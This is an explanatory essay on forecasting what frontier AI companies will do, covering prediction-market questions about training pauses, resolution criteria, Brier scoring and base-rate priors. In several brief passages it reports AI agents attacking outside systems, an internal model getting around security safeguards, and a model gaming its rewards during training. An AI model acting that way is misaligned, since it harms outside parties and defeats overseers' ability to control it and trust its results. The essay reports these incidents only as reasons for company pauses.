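# Forecasting the behaviour of frontier AI developers

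## The companies, the predictions and the three obstacles

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI systems that are among the most capable of their time. Forecasting its behaviour means estimating the probability that it will do a specific thing by a specific date, such as release a given model by June or drop a promise from its safety policy within the year. The methods come from geopolitical forecasting. According to *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, the first purpose of geopolitical forecasting was to make American intelligence reports more useful. By 2023 forecasters were applying these methods to AI companies. The future capabilities of AI systems are a separate subject, relevant here only where they affect what a company is likely to do.

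### Which companies count

In late 2026, lists of frontier AI developers usually include five Western companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI arm; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's company. They also include the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. xAI has merged with the rocket company SpaceX, according to TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese profile of the industry's leaders from August 2026.

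Which companies belong on the list depends on how "frontier model" is defined. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, calls the term a shifting label that lawmakers define by computing power. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. A fixed threshold is simple, but capable models can fall below it. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent frontier models had used no more than 10^26 operations, which backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw as bad news for any scheme that relies on counting compute. A reply to that post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold. A rival with equally efficient methods but less money might not train any model that does.

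*Hurdles* instead defines a leading developer as one that has, within the last two years, carried out a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest ever at that time. If the largest run had used 10^27 operations, a company would qualify with 10^25. This threshold rises as training runs grow, but it includes many companies and depends on records of the largest runs, which may not always exist. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes regulating companies rather than models, because companies now update their models almost weekly and compute thresholds had already missed the first "reasoning" models. Ball was writing about regulation, but the argument also applies to forecasting, because companies make the decisions that forecasters want to predict.

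The set of frontier companies changes quickly under any of these rules. In April 2023, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, counted four: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. It listed Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face as likely to join if their training compute grew about tenfold. Neither list included xAI or any Chinese company. *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, had an estimate of six from 67 forecasters by late 2025. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gives the narrowest count, describing a race between two companies. A forecast that leaves "frontier" undefined could therefore refer to two companies or to ten.

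### What people predict about them

The most obvious questions about releases and delays are whether a company will release a model by a certain date, and under what conditions. In mid-2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 51% chance that some company would release a frontier model in 2029 without a third-party evaluation of its dangerous capabilities. Other forecasts are about training decisions. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), which appeared beside the 51% figure, asked whether any of the three companies would announce before 2026 that it was halting all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. Forecasters gave this a 2.5% chance. There are also questions about expanding training. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 operations before June 2027, and will decide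 the answer using developers' own statements or estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute.

A third group of questions concerns whether a company will keep, weaken or extend its safety framework, the published policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Whether the evaluators would get that access was a natural question to forecast. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the work with them had begun.

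Changes of structure and leadership include mergers, stock market listings and founders' departures. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both moving towards a listing, according to the Associated Press' *AI companies are barrelling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026). By 26 November Anthropic had gone public but OpenAI had not, according to Parekh's scoreboard of that date. Traders on Manifold at one point gave a 47% chance that two top AI companies would merge by the end of 2027, which seems high for such a large event.

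Forecasters have been much more sceptical about cooperation between rivals. In *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), on which the Manifold question was based, Metaculus asked whether three frontier companies would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. Late in 2025, forecasters put the probability at 0.5%. They gave a 7% chance that every frontier developer would be working with at least one other on safety research at the start of 2030. Attitudes in the industry then shifted. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. In September, several chief executives publicly agreed that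 the pace should slow. None of this is the binding joint commitment Metaculus asked about, but by the autumn it would have been a mistake to treat 0.5% as a permanent fact about the industry.

The remaining kind of question is about how companies respond to governments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* listed the participants as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, with no Chinese developer among them. Forecasters can ask whether the signatories will carry out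 the audits, and whether they would accept the same terms as law, an option the White House was considering. These forecasts about conduct overlap with the other kinds, since a delayed release may result from a safety policy, a rival's move or a call from an official.

### Who uses the forecasts

Government officials perhaps need forecasts most urgently. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, lists contingency plans, containment protocols and emergency orders as measures that policymakers cannot use well without knowing how far companies have gone in handing research over to AI. An official who must prepare such a plan in advance is acting on a forecast, even if nobody has put a number on it. Investors are also betting on how companies will behave. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in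 *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Those agreements are premised on a fast pace, and a decision to slow down would change their value. Some investors forecast in public. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, publishes predictions every year and later grades them. The developers themselves need to guess what their rivals will do before deciding whether they can risk waiting.

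*Hurdles* rightly argues that many forecasting questions about AI have aimed only at a general understanding of the field, though forecasts are most useful when someone commissions them for a decision. A legislator choosing between a voluntary code and a statute needs a narrower question than "Will company X change its safety policy?", such as how likely a company is to drop outside testing within two years if no law requires it.

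### Probabilities, base rates and scores

The statement "the company may well delay its next model" can never turn out wrong. Giving a probability and a date, as in "there is a 20% chance that the company delays its next model beyond March", lets readers check a forecaster's accuracy over many forecasts, because events with a 20% chance should happen about one time in five.

Most forecasters begin with a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened in comparable cases. Choosing those cases takes judgement. *Hurdles* gives the example of someone thinking of founding a startup, who could look up the success rate of all startups, all new businesses, or startups founded by friends. For a question about a delayed AI model, the comparable cases might be the company's own past releases, its rivals' releases, or product launches by large software firms, and each could give a different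 base rate.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of fifty events and ten of them occur, those forecasts are well calibrated. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, because someone who gives every event the same base rate can be well calibrated and still have no idea which company will act.

The Brier score measures accuracy more fully. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the event does not happen and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes in 20%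 and says so can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 5% to look decisive raises the expected score to about 0.18.

This measure works less well for rare events, and many of the company decisions that people care about are rare. *Hurdles* describes a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, which will take fifty years on average to happen. Until it does, people who say "zero" have the better record. If it happens in year fifty, a forecaster who said 2% every year has a total penalty of 49 × 0.0004 + 0.9604 = 0.98, and one who said zero has a total of 1.00. After fifty years of scoring, the better forecaster is ahead by only 0.02.

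### Few actors, unclear roles, private decisions

Forecasters of elections or bankruptcies have hundreds of cases to learn from, but watching six AI companies for three years yields only eighteen company-years of data. If a certain decision has occurred once in that time, its rate is about 6% a year, and a second occurrence would double that. The cases are also not independent. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that when Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed his company to the same step. It is hard to say whether a forecaster should count that as two independent decisions or as one decision that another company copied.

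It is also often unclear who inside a company makes the decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can stop the training or release of a system, as opposed to recommending a stop or asking for a delay. Published policies may not answer this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded one company's framework at 25% for its external reporting on governance. The company had set out three stages, "plan; evaluate and mitigate; and decide", without enough detail on which bodies take part in them. If a head of safety can block a release, a forecaster should give heavy weight to safety test results. If that person only advises, the chief executive's commercial position may matter more, and boards and trusts can complicate matters further. These roles are also changing. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, but that AI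 agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

Finally, companies make their decisions in private. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that frontier AI companies decide internally what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, contains a threshold for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In an amended prospectus for its share sale, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In a second amendment, filed on 10 November 2026, it said it had determined that it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) set the two filings side by side. Outsiders could compare the wording, but they could not see the company's deliberation between the filings, including any disagreement.

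### Hidden facts and undecided choices

It is easy to confuse facts that only insiders know with choices that nobody has made yet. Even a complete copy of the company's files would not reveal what those choices will be.

For years, Anthropic knew its own pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, while outsiders could only estimate it. Kaplan (2026) published the curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a month after OpenAI had published its own. That settled what the curve looked like, but other facts remain hidden for commercial reasons. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Disclosing that evidence would not settle everything,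 since METR found that much of it allowed several plausible readings. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that the world cannot currently see what happens inside these companies, and proposes regular figures on AI-led research, oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power.

In the September essay, Amodei writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 and dates the turn towards slowing down to "the last few months". Amodei cites a sharp acceleration in AI progress since about the summer and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. An investigator with full access to Anthropic in January 2026 might have learned a good deal about Amodei's worries and about who would have to agree to a change of course, but could not have discovered the choice itself, because Amodei had not yet made it.

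An outsider often cannot tell which kind of ignorance applies. In August 2026, Siegler noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the race between the companies seemed to have slowed without a formal agreement, and wondered whether this was a brief pause or something more. Some companies may already have decided to hold back, while others may have been waiting to see what their rivals and the White House would do.

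A forecaster's score improves more when a company publishes a decision it has already made than when it publishes how it will make one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a company will delay its next model, and that 30% is a fair estimate. The expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the company has already made a final decision and publishes it, the forecaster can move to 0% or 100%, and the expected score falls to zero. If nobody has decided, the company can still publish who will decide and which test results will count. If this information is equally likely to move the forecaster up to 50% or down to 10%, the expected score falls to 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.17. Most of the uncertainty remains until someone at the company decides.

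## Writing questions about companies that can be settled

Two people could watch the same year of events and give opposite answers to the question "Will AI companies keep their promises?" A forecast can be scored only if its question specifies an actor, an act, a deadline and a source of evidence. For example, Amodei has promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic. A forecaster could ask, "By 30 June 2027, will an outside evaluator state publicly that its staff have had accounts on Anthropic's internal systems for at least three months?" Anthropic's own description of the arrangement would not settle this question, because the evidence has to come from the evaluator. Forecasters call the written rules for deciding yes or no the resolution criteria, and they "resolve" a question by applying them.

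### Promises too vague to break

The LessWrong post *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* began as an attempt to write a question about whether companies would renege on the explicit commitments in their safety frameworks, but many of the commitments proved too vague. Google DeepMind's framework described precautions that "may" be applied. OpenAI said that if a model reached the "critical" level of risk, the company would "focus our efforts" on solving the safety problems, which could mean almost any amount of work. Anthropic promised security that would make it "unlikely" for non-state attackers to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but did not say how unlikely, or who would estimate the probability.

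The author still proposed tests for whether a company has reneged on a commitment. An action is a commitment if the framework says the company "will", "shall" or "commit to" do it, and makes it a baseline or a condition for development, deployment or key security. A company reneges if it formally retracts or weakens the commitment, which anyone can check by comparing versions of the document. It also reneges if it fails to carry out the commitment, but showing this requires credible evidence from the company, a reliable news outlet, a government body or a recognised auditor. Doubtful cases are decided in the company's favour. Anthropic would have broken its promise about theft only if credible reports showed that its leaders thought theft was "not unlikely" and the company then made no attempt to improve security.

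This leniency would prevent some arguments, but a company that knew its security was inadequate and made a token effort would pass. The tests also combine weakened policies, which outsiders can see on the day the company publishes them, with secret breaches, which may never come out. A forecaster could easily think the first likely and the second rare, so they would work better as separate questions. The dates are also inconsistent, because the definition covers commitments made up to the end of 2028 but the question ends in 2027.

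The author also offered a more modest question about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. By the end of 2025, would the trust have appointed as many directors as it was allowed to, including two with technical expertise in AI safety or security? A yes also required no credible reports that employees didn't know when the board could fire the chief executive over safety. Outsiders can check the appointments. The condition about employees is weaker, because it is met whenever they say nothing to journalists, whether or not they know the rules.

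### Questions that Metaculus has resolved

In September 2023, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked one of the clearest questions on Metaculus, *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee*. It covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind separately, with a deadline of 1 January 2025. Three weeks after the deadline, Metaculus resolved it as yes for OpenAI and no for the other two. Creating a board committee is a formal act that a company has little reason to hide, and the separate answers give forecasters some evidence about each company. However, the title leaves it unclear whose board would count for Google DeepMind, which is part of a larger company.

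The same two people opened *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (2023) on the same day, with the same companies and deadline. The question was whether each company would pause a model because it had detected dangerous capabilities. Metaculus resolved it no for all three. Pausing a model might mean halting its training or withdrawing it from use, and a company can easily halt training without outsiders noticing. If a company had stopped a training run in 2024 after an alarming test and told nobody, the question would still have resolved no.

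Forecasters therefore have to estimate both the chance that an act will happen and the chance that it will become public if it does. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company stops a run, and a 50% chance that outsiders find out if it does. The right forecast is 10%. If the question then resolves no, there is still an 11% chance (0.10 divided by 0.90) that the company stopped a run and outsiders did not find out. A long series of noes is therefore weak evidence that companies never stop runs.

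Forecasters did better on Metaculus' *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team* (2024). In early 2025 they gave a 63% chance for 2026, and Metaculus later resolved that part of the question yes. But a single company in the leading group is enough for a yes, so the result does not help predict what Google DeepMind will do. The answer also depends on what counts as a safety team, since a company can move its safety researchers into product groups and say they are doing the same work. Forecasts for 2030 fell from 40% in early 2025 to 28% after the 2026 result, so forecasters apparently did not expect the situation to last.

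In June 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 10% chance that three developers would make the joint statement before 2026. By November, their forecast was 0.5%, after falling 2.3 percentage points in one week. The Metaculus question, *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, resolved as no. The passage of time alone could explain most of the decline. If a 10% chance is spread evenly over six months and nothing has happened by the last six weeks, only about 2.5% is left.

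Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier*, the question about joint safety research in 2030, is still open, and forecasters gave a yes an 11% chance in June 2026. The word "every" is a large part of the reason the forecast is so low, because the answer would be no even if all the large Western companies worked together and one Chinese developer worked alone.

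### Would Anthropic's delay have counted as a pause?

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), a question about halting large training runs for safety reasons, had a deadline of 1 January 2026. Its criteria cover all runs "above a certain size" and add that "The length of the pause does not matter." Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* reproduces these criteria. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an announcement at 3%. By November, none of the three companies had announced a pause, and forecasters had lowered it to 0.1%.

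On 30 November 2026, eleven months after the deadline, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. That was too late to count, but it is still worth asking what would have happened if the deadline had been the end of 2026.

Anthropic is one of the named companies and announced the delay publicly. The length of the delay would not have mattered. The reason also fits, since Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted to improve security and alignment, although no particular incident had prompted the delay.

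The difficulty is with the words "pausing" and "all". Anthropic had postponed a run that had not started, and in the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) nevertheless described it as a pause. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) pointed out that the delay applied to one model's pretraining, not all of the company's research. Smaller projects continued, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), a news summary that cites TechCrunch.

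Smaller projects do not rule out a yes, because the question was only about runs above a certain size, but the criteria do not give that size. If the delayed model was the only very large run Anthropic had planned, the company had in effect paused all its runs above some size. Anyone who chooses the threshold afterwards can make almost any delayed flagship model count. The stricter answer is no, since Anthropic announced a delay to one model and no rule about large runs in general. That seems the better reading, but a yes would be defensible, so the wording would not settle the question.

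Looser wording would have given a different result. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a listing for a real-money contract, resolves to yes if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI should "pause any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 2027. Traders gave this a 13% chance in June 2026. With "any" in place of "all", there is a good case that Anthropic's delay counts as a yes, though someone must still decide whether a postponement is a pause.

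Near misses like this will probably keep happening. People tend to write questions about the dramatic acts that feature in public debate, such as a halt to all large training runs, while companies prefer smaller steps that cost less and are easier to reverse. Besides the delay, AiSeek's summary lists a move of more than 100 technical staff to safety work and a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to develop the next one. Each slows the company a little, but none is clearly a pause. Companies also choose their own words, so a chief executive who has argued against pausing will naturally call a pause something else.

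A narrow list of actors can cause the same problem. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* covers pledges of "specific limitations" on how independently a company's AI systems may act. Forecasters gave such a pledge a 10% chance in July 2026. A public pledge is easy to observe, but one made by Amodei for Anthropic would not count because Anthropic is not on the list.

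### Evidence and deadlines

Outsiders know about Anthropic's delay because Anthropic announced it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished training some models and be using the time for later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake delay. That may be right, but a delay can be measured only against the original schedule, which Anthropic had not published. Without that schedule, a forecaster who relies only on the company's statement is predicting what the company will say about itself.

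Better criteria name a second source, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative does by accepting Epoch AI's estimates. *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026), on the real-money prediction market Polymarket, was about whether Anthropic would make one of its models available again. The rules make official information from Anthropic the main source but also allow "a consensus of credible reporting". They also cover awkward cases in advance. The model's name appearing on the website by mistake would not count, while a return that excluded customers of some nationalities would. Such rules work well for a product that reporters can try themselves. They help less with a training run, because the company's statement may be the only evidence reporters have.

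A well-informed forecast can score badly because of the question's deadline. 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training*, reported the odds that traders gave on 10 October 2026 for a pause by the end of that month. Anthropic announced the pause a month after that deadline. Someone who had said 5% would have had a much better Brier score for October, at 0.0025 against 0.16, despite having less idea of what was coming. It is also unclear when Anthropic decided to pause. If its leaders decided in October and announced it in November, questions about the decision and the announcement would have different answers.

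### Rewriting a faulty question

In the question "Will Anthropic pause training for safety reasons by the end of October?", the actor is clear enough, but "pause" needs a definition. The writer could count any case in which Anthropic stops a model's pretraining, or postpones its planned start, for at least 30 days. This covers runs that have not begun and leaves out brief technical interruptions.

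Outsiders cannot see the planned start date, so the question has to be about a public statement that the delay took place. The question then covers only delays that become public, and its title should make that clear. Outsiders also cannot verify that a delay was "for safety reasons", so the writer can instead require the statement to give safety, alignment or security as one of the company's reasons. A delay that Anthropic blames on both security and a shortage of chips would then count.

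The writer could accept Anthropic's website, its securities filings or a signed essay by its chief executive as evidence of a delay. To avoid relying on the company alone, the writer could also accept reports from a named outside evaluator, or from two major news organisations that have seen internal documents. If none of these sources has reported a delay by the deadline, the answer is no.

One date can be replaced with several, which gives a version like this:

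> Will any of the listed sources state in 2027, by (a) 31 March, (b) 30 June and (c) 31 December, that Anthropic stopped or postponed a model's pretraining for at least 30 days, with safety, alignment or security among its reasons?

The question writer still has to decide how to treat some cases. For example, the delay announced in November 2026 could be extended, and the writer might count an extension only if it adds another 30 days. Delays to a model's release and government-ordered halts would need separate questions.

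With dates in 2026, these rules would have given a clear yes on 30 November. They would also have produced fairer scores. Suppose that in early October one forecaster gave 40% for the end of October, 55% for the end of November and 65% for the end of December, while a sceptic gave 5%, 8% and 10%. The outcomes were no, yes and yes. The first forecaster's average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.2025 + 0.1225) / 3 = 0.16. The sceptic did better on the October question, but their average is much worse, at (0.0025 + 0.8464 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.55.

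The new question is easier to satisfy than the old Metaculus one, and a six-week delay matters less than a halt to all large runs. Someone who cares about a halt should ask about it separately and state the size of the runs in numbers.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. It suits people choosing between policies, but forecasters get a score only if the condition comes true. Metaculus asked when artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would arrive if three developers agreed to constrain their systems before 2026, and when it would arrive if they did not. The forecasts were May 2030 with an agreement and April 2028 without one. The developers made no such agreement, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast.

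Outsiders also have to be able to tell whether the condition came true. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* includes a question about whether a company would renege on a commitment after developing a model that would, "if tested", reach OpenAI's "critical" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one suggested test, an expert develops a new threat with the model's help while a matched expert fails without it. No responsible company would complete that experiment, so the condition might never be settled. Another question in the post is whether US law will require tests for deliberate deception by AI systems, on the condition that it already requires independent testing before public release. Anyone can check that condition by reading the law.

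Conditional forecasts can also show what an overall forecast implies. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 75% chance that some company would release a frontier model in 2029 without a third-party evaluation, and a 34% chance of mandatory AI safety checks before 20 January 2029. If a forecaster accepts both numbers and thinks that mandatory checks would reduce the chance of an unevaluated release to 40%, they must put the chance without checks at (0.75 − 0.34 × 0.40) / 0.66, or about 93%.

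The law may not account for all of the difference between 40% and 93%. A serious accident could make legislators more likely to require checks and also persuade companies to accept outside evaluation without being forced to.

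## Estimating probabilities from a handful of companies

Metaculus opened its question about a safety pause in March 2024, and by the end of 2025 none of the three companies named in it had announced one. Three companies over 22 months make 5.5 company-years. At the start of 2026, a forecaster estimating the probability of a pause by the end of November, another 2.75 company-years, had no pauses in that record to base the estimate on.

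A record of 5.5 company-years with no pauses is far too short to justify estimating a rate of zero. If each company paused once every five years on average, there would still be a 33% chance of seeing no pauses in a record of that length.

### Starting from zero events

Forecasters can start from a range of possible rates and let the record narrow it. Suppose that pauses happen at random, at a constant rate that nobody knows. Before looking at the record, the forecaster describes which rates seem plausible with a gamma distribution, a family of curves that depends here on one number, the shape a. A smaller a gives more weight to rates close to zero. After T company-years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next t company-years is:

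> 1 − (T / (T + t))^a

If the forecaster knew the rate λ, the chance of no event in t company-years would be e^(−λt). Averaging this chance over the rates that are still plausible after T company-years without an event gives (T / (T + t))^a. The formula is 1 minus this average, which is the chance of at least one event.

In the example, T / (T + t) is 5.5 / 8.25, or two thirds. The chance of a pause is 33% with a = 1 and 18% with a = 0.5, so the forecaster's starting assumption, known as the prior, changes the estimate almost twofold.

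There are respectable arguments for both values. Setting a = 1 treats every rate as equally plausible initially. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive the same formula from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at (S + 1) / (T + 2) after S successes in T trials. The result of Laplace's rule depends on how long a trial is. If a trial is 2.75 company-years, the record has two trials without a pause, and the chance of a pause in the next trial is 25%. If a trial is one company-month, the record has 66 trials without a pause, and the chance over the same length of time is 33%. Sevilla and Erdil remove this arbitrary choice by making the trials ever shorter.

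The companies' record cannot show which value of a is best. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) recommends a = 0.5 because it treats the rate and the average time between events consistently, so it does not matter which one the forecaster estimates. *Objective Bayes testing of Poisson versus inflated Poisson models* (2008) objects that any a below 1 makes the curve rise without limit near zero. A third "neutral" option in *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) amounts to a = 0, but it puts the chance of a pause at zero when there are no events on record.

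The choice matters less once events occur, because each one adds 1 to the exponent. By the end of November 2026 the record covered 8.25 company-years. The forecast for the next 2.75 then depends on how many pauses the forecaster counts:

| Pauses counted in 8.25 company-years | Forecast with a = 0.5 | Forecast with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 25% |
| 1 | 35% | 44% |
| 2 | 51% | 58% |
| 5 | 79% | 82% |

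*Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes*, a paper on searches for gravitational waves, shows the same pattern. Changing the prior shifted the results for zero or one detected event but affected them less for five, and few kinds of important decisions by AI companies have happened five times.

In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 3% chance of a pause that year, which amounts to three company-years. With a = 1, a forecast that low would require 97 company-years without a pause, but only 2.5 had passed since the question opened. The forecasters clearly had reasons other than a base rate. They were probably relying on the strict wording of the question and on a belief that companies in a race do not stop, both of which were sensible.

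### Which years and events to count

The count starts in March 2024 only because Metaculus opened the question then. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong post, advises starting the count when the event became much more likely, and averaging over several dates if none is obvious. Starting in January 2021 would give 15 company-years and lower the forecast for 2026 to 8% or 15%, depending on a. However, an AI company had much less reason to pause in 2021, so those early years should get little weight.

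The count of events is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed two earlier interruptions. In February the company discarded three days of a model's training after the model learned to game its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Neither was a full pause, but anyone counting such events before the disclosure would have missed both.

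If only half of all pauses become public, 5.5 company-years without a public pause count as only 2.75 company-years of full observation. The chance of any pause, public or private, in the next 2.75 company-years then rises to 29% with a = 0.5 and 50% with a = 1. The chance of a public pause stays at 18% and 33% respectively, because half of future pauses will also stay private.

The definition of a pause became very important in August 2026, when two developers said they had paused some of their training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused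 AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

A forecaster who counts partial pauses has at least two events by the end of November. One who counts only halts to all large runs may still have none, in which case the first row of the table applies.

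On the looser definition, the formula's estimates were similar to the market's. In June, traders on Solflare gave a 13% chance of such a pause by any of four companies before 2027. Applied to those four companies from March 2024, with no public pauses by June, the formula gives about 10% with a = 0.5 and 19% with a = 1.

### Companies that move together

The August pauses were announced 13 days apart. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each paused independently, once every five years on average, the chance of a second company announcing a pause within 13 days of the first would be about 1.4%, so independence is a poor assumption.

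Companies copy each other and face the same shocks, so several decisions can provide little more evidence than one. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure of its July incident prompted Anthropic's investigation. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes how both companies traced part of the problem to their reinforcement learning environments and built similar monitoring tools. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other.

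A standard correction for this is the effective number of independent cases:

> n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of companies and r is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if they decide independently to 1 if they always do the same thing. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which shrinks more slowly when the items are correlated. With r = 0.5, five companies count as 5 / 3, or about 1.7 independent ones. Adding more companies hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 2 at that correlation.

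For three companies with r = 0.5, the effective number is 1.5, so the 5.5 company-years shrink to 2.75. This correction matters most for forecasts about a single company. With a = 1, the chance that Anthropic would pause in the first eleven months of 2026 rises from 14% to 25%, because the fact that the other two companies haven't paused is weaker evidence about Anthropic. The chance that at least one of the three would pause stays at 33%, because the correction reduces future company-years by the same proportion as past ones.

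These figures are rough. The correction is exact for averages of equally correlated quantities, but not for rare events, and we cannot measure r from a record without any events. The correction also ignores correlation over time. A company that did not pause in 2024 had many of the same leaders and plans in 2025, so its second year without a pause adds less evidence than the first.

The correlation also affects how to count the August pauses. If they count as two events, the table gives 51% or 58% for the next 2.75 company-years. If they count as one shared response to the summer's incidents, which seems closer to the truth, it gives 35% or 44%.

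It is harder to say whether Anthropic's delay in November was a separate event. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, but *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards.

### Pooling the companies

A forecaster could give every company the same rate or estimate each one from its own record. The first approach ignores real differences, and the second leaves a company that has never paused with a rate of zero. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each company's rate towards the group's. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) uses it for reports of drug side effects. Adapted to companies, its formula for the estimated rate is:

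> (s + k) / (s/m + T)

The company has had k events in T years, m is the group's yearly rate, and s sets how strongly the forecaster pulls the company's estimated rate towards m. In effect, the forecaster adds s imaginary events and s/m imaginary years to the company's record.

If we count only the August pauses, the group had two events in 8.25 company-years, so m is 0.24. Each company's record covers 2.75 years. With s = 1, OpenAI and Anthropic each get a rate of 0.29 a year, and Google DeepMind, which had no events, gets 0.15.

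It is hard to choose s, and the estimates depend heavily on it. Google DeepMind's rate is 0.03 a year with s = 0.1 and 0.23 with s = 10. Drug researchers can estimate s from many drugs and side effects, but a forecaster can learn almost nothing from three companies about how much AI companies differ in general. Partial pooling therefore replaces one arbitrary choice with another, though it stops the forecaster from treating a company with no recorded pauses as incapable of pausing.

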